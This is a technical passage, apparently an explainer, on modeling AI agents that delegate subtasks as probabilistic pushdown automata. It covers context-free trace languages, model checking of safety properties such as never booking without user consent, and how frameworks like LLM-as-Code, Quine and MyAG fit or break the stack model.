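# Pushdown automata as models of AI agents that delegate subtasks: context-free traces and probabilistic verification

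## What are a pushdown automaton, a trace and a probabilistic model of an agent?

A pushdown automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states and one stack, a memory that can grow without limit but gives access only to the newest entry. It is the standard model of programs whose procedures call one another. A call puts a record on the stack, and a return removes it. Some AI agents work similarly. An agent that plans a trip may open a subtask for the outward journey, finish it, and go back to planning the trip. If the software around the agent enforces this pattern strictly, the mathematics of pushdown automata applies to the agent. Adding probabilities then makes it possible to calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to book a flight that the user never confirmed.

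### The agent loop and its controller

A language model by itself turns one text into another. An agent puts the model in a loop with tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes a typical case. The program sends the model the user's request and some instructions, and the model either writes a final answer to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

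The program around the language model is called the controller, or, in OpenAI's terminology, the harness. "Controller" is the more general name. The controller determines which actions the model may take and what information carries over from one step to the next. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory of agents on the controller and treats the model as a random component that picks among the permitted actions. This is sensible because a controller is ordinary code that an engineer can read, while nobody has a short, exact description of a large language model.

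Tool outputs can be texts of any length, but the machines defined below read symbols from a finite alphabet, so someone must first sort the outputs into finitely many kinds, such as "flight found", "no flight" and "error". Koohestani and colleagues assume that this has already been done, both for the observations the agent receives and for the arguments of the tool calls it makes.

An agent can also delegate subtasks as part of its loop. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, a parent agent can create a sub-agent for a subtask. The sub-agent runs until it completes the subtask or fails, and it produces a result. Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, by default to a depth of at most 3.

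### Finite automata, stacks and pushdown automata

Suppose an agent's log records only the names of its actions, in order. A formal language is a set of such sequences, and an automaton defines a language by accepting the sequences in it and rejecting all others.

The simplest kind, the finite automaton, has a finite set of states, an input alphabet, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. It reads the log from left to right and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. For example, three states are enough to recognize the logs in which an agent searches any number of times and then answers (`answer`, `search answer`, `search search answer` and so on): one for "still searching", one for "has answered" (the accepting state), and one for logs that have broken this pattern. A language that some finite automaton accepts is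 called a regular language.

No finite automaton accepts exactly the logs in which an agent opens some number of nested subtasks and then closes them all, so that `open open close close` is correct and `open open close` is not. An automaton with k states can only "count to k" (Geuvers and Rot, 2016, *Pushdown automata*). There are k + 1 possible beginnings with 0 to k `open` entries, so at least two of them, with i and j entries, leave the automaton in the same state. If it accepts when i `close` entries follow the first beginning, as it should, it also accepts when i `close` entries follow the second, where the numbers do not match.

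A stack removes this limit. The machine can push a symbol onto the top of the stack or pop the top symbol off, but it can't reach a lower symbol until it has popped those above it, so the last symbol in is the first out. In the 2020 MIT lecture *Pushdown Automata, Conversion of CFG to PDA and Reverse Conversion*, Sipser compares the stack to the spring-loaded pile of plates in a cafeteria.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with such a stack. Its definition has the five parts above and a sixth, the stack alphabet, which lists the symbols the stack can hold. Each move depends on the current state, the next input symbol and the top of the stack, and it sets the new state and replaces the top of the stack. A move may also skip the input or the stack. For the logs of nested subtasks, the machine pushes a token at every `open`, pops one at every `close`, and accepts if the stack is empty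 at the end. On `open open close close`, the stack holds one token, then two, then one, then none.

Pushdown automata accept exactly the context-free languages. These languages can also be defined by grammars in which each rule replaces a single symbol with a string, regardless of the symbols around it, which is why they are called context-free. Two rules generate the logs in the example: S becomes `open` S `close`, or S becomes nothing. Every regular language is context-free, but not every context-free language is regular, as the nested logs show.

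A single stack also has limits. Geuvers and Rot give an example of a language that no pushdown automaton accepts. It consists of the sequences with n of one symbol, then n of a second, then n of a third. In an agent's log, this could be n `open` entries, then n `close` entries, then n `audit` entries. Roughly, the machine uses up its count when it compares the first two groups, so it has no count left to compare with the third. A table in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the machines by their access to memory. A pushdown automaton can reach only the top entry of its stack, while a Turing machine, the general model of a computer, can reach every entry of an unlimited tape.

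Sipser's pushdown automata are also non-deterministic, meaning that the machine may have several possible moves at the same point, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of moves leads to acceptance. This suits an agent, whose controller usually permits more than one next action. But such an automaton only separates possible logs from impossible ones, without showing which of the possible logs are common.

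### Traces and safety properties

A run of the agent is its full history, including the controller's state and memory at every step. The trace of a run is the finite sequence of (observation, action) pairs, without the state or memory. Koohestani and colleagues use pairs because a log of action names leaves out what the agent saw. Their example is a controller that has to book a flight to London for under $500. One trace of such a controller might be (user's request, check calendar), (date free, search flights), (flight found, ask user), (user agrees, book).

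The model picks its actions at random, so each trace has a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that produce it. The trace language for a given controller and environment is the set of traces whose probability is above zero, however small.

A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, so a finite stretch of a trace is enough to prove a violation. An example is "never book before the user has agreed". "The agent finishes at some point" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has been running, it might still finish. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example "authenticate before data access", along with a probabilistic version, which requires the probability of accessing data without prior authentication to be less than 0.01.

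Checking such a rule usually becomes a question of reachability, which is whether the system can get from its start into a certain set of states, or how likely it is to. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. A domain expert defines which states are unsafe, and the safety property becomes "the system never reaches a state with the label unsafe".

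### Markov chains, decision processes and model checkers

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on earlier ones. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Wang and colleagues estimate such a chain from recorded behaviour. Of 184 recorded moves out of the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 led to the state with the stove on, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85%.

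A terminal state represents an event that ends a run. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines it as a state that leads back to itself with probability 1. An unsafe state is often terminal because nothing later in the run can change whether the harm occurred.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choice to a Markov chain. In each state, a rule called the scheduler, or policy, selects one of the available actions. The next state is then drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads to the intended tile with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a tile off to the side. Fixing the scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, because only the random transitions remain.

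On the slippery grid, the choices belong to the agent. Koohestani and colleagues also use choices to represent parts of the environment without assigned probabilities, such as a tool that behaves in ways the model does not describe. We can then calculate the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any scheduler, which amounts to assuming that the tool behaves as badly as it can.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that answers these questions, given a formal model of the system and a formal property. Engineers often write the model in the language of PRISM, a widely used checker, and the property in PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities. A typical question in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a checker named Storm, is whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1. The checker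 returns a verdict, satisfied or violated, and the exact probability in the model.

Researchers have so far done little probabilistic verification of language-model agents. Of the studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* included, only *ProbGuard* treated safety probabilistically, and none ran a PRISM-style check of PCTL properties on an agent's plans.

### The two-subtask agent

A probabilistic pushdown automaton (pPDA) is a pushdown system whose moves have probabilities. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion* (Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues, 2010) uses a definition in which each rule names a state and a top stack symbol, and gives a new state, a string of at most two symbols that replaces the top, and a probability. The probabilities for each state and top symbol add up to 1. The automaton generates behaviour rather than reading input. Its configuration, meaning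 the current state and the whole stack, determines the probability of every next step, so a pPDA is a compact description of a Markov chain with infinitely many states. Brázdil and colleagues note that the same rules describe programs with procedures. The state holds the program's global data, each stack symbol stands for an open procedure with its local data, a call pushes a symbol and a return pops one. *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2021) also uses pPDAs to model such programs.

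The two-subtask agent is a small pPDA of this kind, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic short. Its three states are running, returning and unsafe. Its stack holds one symbol, called a frame, for each open task. W stands for the active task, R1 for a task waiting for its first subtask, and R2 for a task waiting for its second.

| State | Top of stack | Probability | New state | Replaces the top | Meaning |
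|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| running | W | 0.59 | returning | nothing | The task finishes and its frame leaves the stack |
| running | W | 0.40 | running | W R1 | The task waits as R1 and its first subtask opens above it |
| running | W | 0.01 | unsafe | W | The agent commits an unsafe action |
| returning | R1 | 1 | running | W R2 | The first subtask is over and the second opens |
| returning | R2 | 1 | returning | nothing | The second subtask is over, so the waiting task finishes too |
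| unsafe | any | 1 | unsafe | the same symbol | The run has ended and nothing changes any more |

The left-hand symbol of a pair is the new top. The agent starts in the state running with a single W, and it has completed its work when it is in the state returning with an empty stack. The remaining combinations, such as running with R1 on top, never occur. (The formal definition wants a rule for them as well, and a move that changes nothing will do.)

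The rules make the strong assumption that a subtask ten levels down splits, finishes or goes wrong with the same probabilities as the user's original task, because these probabilities depend only on the state and the top symbol. The agent also has just one returning state. The model needs a second one if the caller's next move is to depend on whether the subtask succeeded or failed. Brázdil and colleagues use two such states in a program that evaluates a tree of logical "and" and "or" nodes. The states represent the return values 0 and 1, and the caller's next move depends on which value it receives.

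In a sample run, the agent's task is a trip. The agent splits it into the outward journey and the journey home, then splits the outward journey into a train to the airport and a flight.

| Step | What happens | Probability | State | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user asks for a trip | | running | W |
| 1 | The trip splits; the outward journey opens | 0.40 | running | W R1 |
| 2 | The outward journey splits; the train opens | 0.40 | running | W R1 R1 |
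| 3 | The train is settled | 0.59 | returning | R1 R1 |
| 4 | The flight opens | 1 | running | W R2 R1 |
| 5 | The flight is settled | 0.59 | returning | R2 R1 |
| 6 | The outward journey is settled | 1 | returning | R1 |
| 7 | The journey home opens | 1 | running | W R2 |
| 8 | The journey home is settled | 0.59 | returning | R2 |
| 9 | The trip is settled | 1 | returning | empty |

The probability of this exact run is 0.40² × 0.59³, or about 3.3%. If the agent had booked the flight in step 5 without the user's consent, the run would have ended in the state unsafe, with W R2 R1 still on the stack. That shorter run has a probability of 0.40² × 0.59 × 0.01, or just under 0.1%. The probability of an unsafe action across all possible runs is harder to calculate and needs an equation, because infinitely many runs contribute to it.

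### Why a loop needs no stack and nested subtasks do

An agent that repeats a search until it finds a flight may search a hundred times, but its controller needs no more information on the hundredth search than on the first. One state is enough to record that the agent is still searching. No other task is waiting for the search to end, and the program always continues with the same step afterwards.

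In the sample run, the agent is in the same state, returning, after step 3 and after step 8, but it has to open a flight subtask in the first case and finish the trip in the second. The top stack symbol, R1 or R2, determines which it does. The symbols underneath also matter, because each eventually reaches the top. When d callers are waiting, each can be an R1 or an R2, so there are 2^d possible stacks below the active task. Ten callers give 1,024 stacks, and each leads to a different sequence of calls and returns, even if every open subtask from then on finishes without splitting. A finite automaton would need a separate state for each stack, and because the depth has no limit, no finite number of states is enough.

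Counting the open tasks would not be enough either. The stacks R1 R2 and R2 R1 both hold two callers, but the agent next opens a subtask with the first and closes one with the second. The order of access also matters. A queue releases its oldest entry first, so it would deliver the result of the train booking in step 3 to the trip instead of to its caller, the outward journey. The agent model in *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a stack for the same purpose, pushing the caller's updated context onto it when a "sub-quest" opens.

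## Which agents really have a control stack?

An agent that delegates subtasks doesn't necessarily fit the pushdown model, because it may keep its memory somewhere other than a stack, for example in a transcript that every later step rereads. In *Are Agents Just Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) use the name "context-free agent" for a controller that does fit. The definition below follows their heavily revised version of January 2026, retitled *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*

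### The definition of a context-free agent

A context-free agent has a finite set of control states and a finite stack alphabet. Each move depends on the control state, the top stack symbol and the latest observation. The move produces a new control state and an action, and replaces the top symbol with a word of stack symbols. As in the two-subtask agent, the move is a return if this word is empty and a call if it has two symbols. A single symbol leaves the stack depth unchanged. The controller may allow several moves for the same control state, top symbol and observation.

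The two-subtask agent satisfies this part of the definition with three control states and three stack symbols. Its rule table omits observations and actions, but both are easy to add. For example, if the agent is running with W on top of the stack and observes that the trip needs two bookings, the controller could permit the action `open`, which replaces W with W R1.

The definition also requires an enforcement mechanism, something in the architecture that stops any other memory from lasting between steps. This is the demanding part, because a language model can use whatever is in its prompt. A controller that builds each prompt from only the control state, the top frame and the new observation limits the model to that information. If the controller pastes in the whole transcript instead, the model can base its choice on an event that the stack no longer records. Koohestani and colleagues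 list this among the limitations of their theory. Their pushdown result holds only if the program manages the prompt like a stack and no information from elsewhere influences the flow of control.

The 2025 version also states that, under strict nesting, a subtask may return only to its own caller, control may not jump to a frame below the top, and subtasks may not run in parallel with interleaved stacks.

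The finite stack alphabet is an assumption too. A frame in a real agent usually contains text, such as the wording of the subtask and some notes, and there are infinitely many possible texts. The modeler has to sort the frames into finitely many kinds, as R1 and R2 do for waiting callers. If the agent's next move depends on details that this sorting discards, the model is wrong even if the program always pushes and pops its frames correctly.

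### From product names to enforced constraints

The 2025 version claimed a "formal equivalence" between types of agent and types of automaton. It matched agents with a fixed amount of memory to finite automata, agents with a stack to pushdown automata, and agents with unlimited memory that they can read and rewrite anywhere to Turing machines. It defined an agent's language as the set of observation sequences that bring the agent to the end of an execution, whether or not it succeeds at its task.

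The proof that agents with a stack are equivalent to pushdown automata is short because the two definitions have the same components. The agent's states, stack alphabet and moves become those of the automaton, unchanged, and vice versa. The proof is correct, but we learn very little about software from it, because the only hard part is determining whether a given program satisfies the definition.

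The 2025 version used a table that classified frameworks by name. It listed CrewAI and the hierarchical form of AutoGen, two frameworks in which a manager agent hands tasks to workers, as context-free. It listed LangGraph, in which a programmer lays out the agent's steps as a graph, as context-free if the graph has no cycles and Turing-complete (able to compute anything a Turing machine can) if it has some. But a fixed graph without cycles has only finitely many paths, so a finite automaton can follow it, and a cycle by itself adds no memory, as in the loop that repeats a flight search. The class depends on how much data the steps can store and who can read it later, which can't be determined from a product name.

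The revision fixes most of this. Its claims are about the traces an agent can produce if the agent's architecture enforces a given memory limit. Its table classifies patterns by their configuration, so the same framework can fall into different classes. It also adds the agent's actions to the moves and assigns the moves probabilities. The 2025 version assumed that the model always chose its most likely action, and acknowledged that this may fail when the model samples its output.

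### One booking task with three kinds of memory

The revised paper works through finite-state, stack and read/write designs for a flight-booking controller. The task looks much the same to the user in all three.

A finite-state design needs one state for each stage, such as checking the calendar, searching, asking the user and booking. If the user turns down a flight, the controller goes back to the search stage, and it can do so any number of times. To check that the agent never books before the user agrees, an engineer only has to confirm that every transition into the booking stage starts from the state in which the user has agreed.

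A stack becomes useful if a stage can turn into a task of its own. Suppose the calendar shows a meeting on the day of the flight. The agent opens a subtask to move the meeting, and that subtask opens another to find a free room. Once a room is found, the controller has to return to the meeting and then to the flight. A finite-state design can handle this only if its author has foreseen every combination of interrupted tasks.

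In a read/write design, the agent keeps a notebook that it can consult and edit at any step. It can compare today's price with one it wrote down forty steps earlier, or change its plan because of a remark the user made at the start. Because of this freedom, no algorithm can decide for every such controller whether it could ever book without consent. Testing and monitoring are still possible, but both are incomplete.

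Koohestani and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the weakest memory that is enough for the task. In the 2025 version, they reduce this choice to whether the task needs memory of past events and, if so, whether last-in-first-out access is enough. They also suggest a compromise, putting a small verifiable controller between a Turing-complete agent and its tools. The booking agent could then keep its notebook, while a finite-state gate releases the booking call only after the user has agreed. The consent rule would hold whatever the notebook contained, provided that the gate is the only way to book.

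### The Quest Graph

*Computability of Agentic Systems*, by Chatavut Viriyasuthee, reaches pushdown automata from a different starting point, a model that can read only a limited context at each step. It examines how much such a model can compute when its working memory is a graph. Each node of this "Quest Graph" has a fixed goal and a response that the agent can fill in, both drawn from finite sets. The agent reads one node, the focus, and a limited number of its neighbours. It can then create a node, stop, or write a response and move the focus to a neighbour.

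Without further restrictions, this is already Turing-complete, because the nodes can form a line that serves as the tape of a Turing machine, and the agent can move along it and rewrite the responses.

The paper then restricts the agent to moving forward. A new node can only be a child of the focus, and must be either an input, such as a tool's output, or a sub-quest. When the agent opens a sub-quest, it marks the current node as a parent and moves to the child. When it completes the sub-quest, it writes the response and returns to the parent. It can stop only at the root, and each node has a fixed maximum number of children. Viriyasuthee proves that this restricted process is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which never has more than one possible move.

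The proof turns each of the finitely many possible views of the focus and its neighbours into a state of the automaton. Opening a sub-quest pushes the parent's view onto the stack, and completing it pops that view and adds the child's response. The two-subtask agent's symbols R1 and R2 can be read in the same way, with R1 as the view of a parent with no completed child and R2 as the view of a parent that has one response.

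Without the limit on children, a node could collect results forever. Its list of results would then be an unlimited memory, and the paper classes this version of the process as Turing-complete. With the limit, the process is still as powerful as deterministic pushdown automata in general. In the converse direction of the proof, the agent stays within the limit by opening a copy of the current node as a new sub-quest and continuing there.

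Letting the agent look up the responses of earlier nodes that are no longer in view is a larger change. If the look-up labels come from an unlimited set, the process is Turing-complete again, because the stack stores the tape to the left of the machine's head and the look-ups supply the cells to the right. Retrieval from a fixed, finite set of labels doesn't have this effect. So knowing that an agent has a retrieval tool isn't enough to determine its class.

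Viriyasuthee also calculates how much extra work the stack discipline can cause. In the worst case, each task in a series needs the results of all earlier ones, and every response has a fixed maximum size. An agent that can't look up earlier results has to redo those tasks each time it needs them. For 20 such tasks, the paper's lower bound is 2^19, or 524,288 operations. An agent with look-ups only has to go through the 190 dependencies between the tasks, with some extra work for each search. Trip planning has a milder form of the same problem if the flight and the hotel both depend on a visa check whose result the agent can neither remember nor pass along. Avoiding this repeated work is a good reason to break the stack discipline, so developers who do so aren't necessarily careless.

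### Why the two papers disagree about ReAct

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the common loop in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. In the 2025 version of their paper, Koohestani and colleagues classify it as Turing-complete because the model can freely read and write its scratchpad. Their revision classifies it as finite-state or Turing-complete, depending on the memory the configuration allows. *Computability of Agentic Systems* classifies it as a pushdown automaton.

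The disagreement comes from what counts as memory. Koohestani and colleagues count the scratchpad and any external store. This memory has finitely many possible contents if its size has a fixed limit and works like a tape if it doesn't, so neither case has a stack. Viriyasuthee instead describes the loop as a tree of quests in which the agent sees only its current task and the neighbouring nodes. The unlimited part of the memory is then the chain of waiting parent tasks, which is a stack.

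The first description seems more accurate for the plain loop, because an agent that only calls tools and reads their outputs never opens a sub-quest. In Viriyasuthee's process, it stays at the root, where it can collect only a fixed number of inputs before it must stop. Such a process is a pushdown automaton only in the trivial sense that every finite automaton is one with an unused stack. The pushdown label becomes informative when the loop can also delegate and the details of a finished subtask are no longer visible.

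A finite context window makes a loop finite-state in theory, but that isn't much practical help either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of just 1,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible contents. No tool can examine them one by one, so a useful finite-state model needs an abstraction.

### What current designs push, return and leave behind

Three designs from 2026 come closer to real calls and returns. In *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent is an ordinary program that controls the loops and branches and calls the language model like any other function. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs every agent as a separate operating-system process, which can start further processes for subtasks. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) is a framework in which one agent system can contain another and call it like a function. It can either reset the subsystem before each call (stateless mode) or keep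 its state between calls (stateful mode).

| Design | What a call pushes | What a return gives the caller | What the stack model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-Code | A frame for the called function | A return value and a one-line summary | The running call reads the contexts of all its callers; functions that the agent has rewritten stay rewritten |
| Quine | A new process with its own mission and context window | Output text and an exit status from 0 to 255 | A file system that all processes share by default |
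| MyAG, stateless | A subsystem in its initial state | The result of the function call | Variables and memories that other components can read |
| MyAG, stateful | The subsystem as its last call left it | The result of the function call | As above, and the subsystem's own memory |

Some of the entries in the last column do little harm. Suppose the subtasks of the two-subtask agent share a file that records only whether the trip is still within budget. The file has two possible contents, so it can become part of the control state. The agent then has six control states instead of three and is still context-free. If the file is instead a growing list of every price the agent has seen, and any subtask can search it, no finite number of control states is enough. Extra memory can be included in the control state only if it is bounded, and the bound must be small enough for the model to be useful.

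#### Reading the frames below the top

Suppose that in LLM-as-Code, the trip task has called the outward-journey task, which has called the train-booking task. The train booking runs with the full contexts of both callers in its prompt. When it returns, the program releases its frame, and the outward journey keeps a one-line summary. The next task, the flight booking, gets the same two contexts plus that summary, but none of the train booking's intermediate work. The program stores the complete history for debugging but never includes all of it in one call to the model.

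Qi and colleagues contrast their design with LangGraph, where every node reads and writes a shared state object. In their design, a finished branch leaves only its return value in the context, which is close to what a pushdown automaton does on a return. They state that the length of the prompt depends on the depth of the call rather than on the number of steps so far. But a task that calls a thousand subtasks one after another collects a thousand return values. To keep the set of possible frames finite, the program would need a limit on the number of children, as the Quest Graph does.

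The departure is more serious when the running call can access its callers, since a pushdown automaton can read only the top of its stack. Suppose an agent's deepest subtask goes through its callers and writes an `audit` entry for each before it returns. With n levels, the log contains n `open`, n `audit` and n `close` entries, in that order. No pushdown automaton can recognize the set of such logs for all n.

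This problem has a workaround if the subtask needs only limited information from its callers. Suppose the only relevant fact is whether the budget is low, medium or high. Each call can copy that level into the new frame, and the copy stays correct because the callers can't change anything while they wait. The two-subtask agent would then have nine stack symbols instead of three, and only the top one would affect the next move. The program would have to put the budget level into the prompt in place of the callers' texts, because any detail in those texts could influence the model's choice and make the probability of the next move depend on the whole stack.

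LLM-as-Code also lets an agent rewrite its own functions. When a function fails its tests, the language model writes a replacement, and if the replacement passes every test, the program uses it in all later calls. A subtask can thus change the agent's behaviour long after its frame has been popped from the stack. Since there is no limit to the new code the language model can write, a fixed list of control states can't cover the possibilities. A developer who wants to model the agent as a pushdown automaton would have to switch this feature off or build a new automaton after each change.

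The design doesn't seem to make agents less capable. Qi and colleagues used three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, to test a version that operates a computer through its graphical interface. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, it succeeded in 86.8% of the tasks, while the public leaderboard gives 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The two agents differ in both their control loop and how they handle context, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the stack on its own.

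#### Processes that share files

Quine's operations match the moves of a pushdown automaton quite well. Starting a child process and waiting for it is a call, and the child's exit is a return. The exit status is an almost ideal return value for a formal model, because it has only 256 possible values and zero conventionally means success. The output text can be of any length, so the model still needs an abstraction of it.

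A Quine agent can also replace itself with a copy that has the same mission and an empty context window. This corresponds to replacing the top symbol of the stack without changing the stack's depth. In a test with an input of 178,000 tokens, an agent did this nine times, each time saving its progress in environment variables, which are named values that belong to the process. Child processes get their own copies of these variables and can't alter the parent's. This fits the stack model, in which symbols below the top can't be changed.

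A stack is a poor model of the file system, since files remain when a process is replaced or ends. In one exploratory run, Ke gave an agent eight turns to search 1,000 files for any that contained something other than random text. The agent started ten workers, and some of these started 25 more in total, for a total of 36 sessions on three levels. The workers ran in parallel and coordinated through the file system, neither of which a single stack can describe.

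An operator could configure Quine more strictly. A parent can wait for each child before it continues, and the operating system can give processes separate views of the file system. If each child also had only a private directory that disappeared when it finished, the design would come much closer to the definition, though Ke doesn't test such a configuration. Because the same program may or may not have a control stack depending on how someone starts it, the revised classification by configuration makes more sense than one by name.

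#### Subagents that remember

The two modes of MyAG differ only in whether a subsystem keeps its memory between calls. In Zhang's example, a top-level system has to find a paper on the internet and analyse it, so it calls one subsystem for the web and another for files. In stateless mode, a second call to the web subsystem starts from the same point as the first, whereas in stateful mode it starts from whatever the first call left in memory.

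In the trip example, this would mean that a flight-search subagent remembers the outward flight when the agent calls it again for the journey home. Information then passes from one subtask to another without going through the caller, so the top frame no longer determines which moves the subagent can make or how likely they are. The subagent's memory can go into the control state, like the budget file, if it holds only one of a few airlines, but not if it holds the entire transcript.

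Stateless mode isn't enough to guarantee a stack either. In MyAG, one agent can access another agent's memory, and the steps of a workflow share variables. The framework can also save the states of a run and resume from any of them. One of its search strategies always continues from the saved state with the highest score, so control can jump to a state that isn't the most recent one. Resetting and switching between states took 11.4% of the running time under this strategy, compared with 1.3% when the agent followed a single path.

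### What coding agents do

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each in one fixed version. Seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. The agents range from Agentless, which runs a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop, to Moatless Tools, which searches a tree of possible solutions. Eleven combine several kinds of loop, for example by placing a test-and-repair cycle inside a larger plan.

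The main loop of these agents is therefore usually not a system of nested calls. The open question is more often how to model its memory. In the loop that OpenAI describes for its coding agent, earlier tool outputs stay in the prompt, so they remain available to later steps. Rombaut found seven strategies for shortening an overlong context, and considerable variety in how the agents store their state. A stack model of such an agent would have to account for what remains after shortening as well as what the agent pushes and pops.

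Delegation to subagents appears in the survey as a tool that the model can call and as one of five themes across the designs. The selection of agents probably makes delegation look rarer than it is. The 13 agents first appeared between June 2023 and March 2025, and Rombaut left out frameworks whose main purpose is to coordinate several agents. He also had to exclude products without readable source code, including Claude Code and Cursor. Outsiders can see that a subagent in these products starts and returns a result, but they can't check the code to see what else it leaves behind.

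## Which traces can such an agent produce, and does a depth limit change the answer?

Koohestani and colleagues prove that the traces of a context-free agent, one whose only unbounded memory is a stack, form a context-free language. A finite set of grammar rules can therefore describe every trace the agent can produce, however deeply it delegates.

### The logs of the two-subtask agent

In the log of the two-subtask agent, let c mean that a task opens, w that a task does its work without splitting, r that a task returns, and u that the agent commits the unsafe action. Each letter stands for one (observation, action) pair. The user's request opens the first task, so every log starts with c.

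A task that finishes without splitting leaves the log c w r. A task that splits leaves c, then the whole log of its first subtask, then that of its second, and finally r. With S for a finished task and a bar between alternatives, two rules generate the logs of all completed runs:

S → c w r | c S S r

The sample run, which covers the train, the flight and the journey home, produces the log c c c w r c w r r c w r r.

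Unfinished and unsafe runs need a second grammar symbol, I, for a task that has opened but not returned:

I → c | c w | c u | c I | c S | c S I | c S S

For example, c S I describes a task whose first subtask has returned and whose second has not. If the agent books the flight without the user's consent, the log is c c c w r c u. Together with the empty log, S and I cover every log the agent can produce.

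### The theorem and its proof

Koohestani and colleagues build a pushdown automaton that reads traces instead of producing them. It has the agent's control states and stack alphabet, and its input symbols are the (observation, action) pairs. For every move the controller permits, the automaton has one that reads the corresponding pair and changes the state and the top of the stack in the same way. All its states are accepting, so it rejects a trace only if it runs out of moves before the trace ends.

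The published proof is a short sketch. The full proof is by induction on the length of the trace and has to show two things.

The automaton accepts every trace the agent can produce. If a trace has non-zero probability, at least one run produces it, and the automaton can copy that run. As long as the automaton has the same state and stack as the agent, its rules include the agent's next move, so the two still match after that move. The automaton therefore reads the trace to the end.

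The agent can produce every trace the automaton accepts. Each move on the automaton's path corresponds to a move the controller permits, so the agent can follow the same path. The probability that it does so is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive.

The automaton thus accepts exactly the agent's trace language. Since pushdown automata accept only context-free languages, the trace language is context-free.

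### From the automaton to a grammar

The rules for S above came from inspecting the agent, but a standard construction derives such rules from any pushdown automaton. It uses one grammar symbol for each triple ⟨p, X, q⟩, where p and q are states and X is a stack symbol. The triple generates every string the automaton can read when it starts in state p with X on top of the stack and ends in state q once X and anything pushed in its place have been removed.

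If a move from state p pops X and leads to q, the triple ⟨p, X, q⟩ generates the letter that the move reads. If a move from p instead replaces X with Y Z and leads to a state s, the automaton first clears Y from the stack, which takes it from s to some state t, and then clears Z, which takes it from t to q. The triple ⟨p, X, q⟩ then generates the letter followed by ⟨s, Y, t⟩ and ⟨t, Z, q⟩, with one such rule for every state t. In an agent, t is the state in which the caller resumes. If the controller has separate states for success and failure, t shows whether the subtask returned success or failure.

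The two-subtask agent gives four useful rules:

| What the agent does | Grammar rule |
|---|---|
| A task finishes without splitting | ⟨running, W, returning⟩ → w r |
| A task splits | ⟨running, W, returning⟩ → c ⟨running, W, returning⟩ ⟨returning, R1, returning⟩ |
| The second subtask opens | ⟨returning, R1, returning⟩ → c ⟨running, W, returning⟩ ⟨returning, R2, returning⟩ |
| The caller returns | ⟨returning, R2, returning⟩ → r |

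If we write A for ⟨running, W, returning⟩ and substitute the last two rules into the second, we get A → w r | c A c A r. The user's request puts a c in front of A, which gives c A, the S of the earlier grammar. Three states and three stack symbols give 27 triples, but only the three on the left of these rules generate anything. For instance, triples that end in the state unsafe generate nothing, because an unsafe run never pops its stack.

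This version of the construction covers only runs that empty the stack. To cover the unfinished and unsafe logs, we can add a state that the automaton may enter at any time and in which it empties the stack without reading anything.

### What the theorem assumes

The step with the positive numbers requires the language model to have a non-zero chance of choosing every move the controller permits. Koohestani and colleagues state this assumption for finite-state agents, and the pushdown proof needs it too. The assumption fails if, for example, the program always takes the model's most likely output. They mention that removing the zero-probability moves from the automaton fixes this. Leaving those moves in is harmless for safety rules, because the automaton still accepts every trace the agent can produce, along with some it can't, so a rule that holds for all accepted traces also holds for the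 agent.

The environment can rule out traces as well. Suppose an agent with no stack sends any number of train and flight requests to a booking service, which later confirms them in the order they arrived. The set of possible logs isn't context-free, because a stack would release the requests in reverse order. Only the booking service has unbounded memory here. Koohestani and colleagues explicitly don't limit the computing power of external tools. Their automaton has a move for an observation if any configuration represented by the current state could receive it, so it would also accept logs with the confirmations in the wrong order. The theorem gives the exact trace language only if the possible next observations don't depend on such hidden memory, and a larger set otherwise.

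The abstraction can also add traces that the real agent never produces. Suppose a modeler merges R1 and R2 into one symbol for "waiting". After each return, the automaton can then either open another subtask or finish the caller. It therefore accepts c c w r r, in which a task returns after a single subtask, as well as logs in which a task has three subtasks. To prevent this, Koohestani and colleagues require the abstraction to preserve whatever determines the permitted moves, although they state this condition formally only for finite-state agents.

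Merging configurations in this way can add traces but cannot remove them, so a safety rule that holds in the merged model also holds for the agent. But a model checker may report a violation on a trace that no real run produces. Koohestani and colleagues propose using these false alarms to improve the model. An engineer examines the reported trace, finds the distinction that the abstraction lost, and splits the state or symbol to restore it.

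### Which context-free languages can arise

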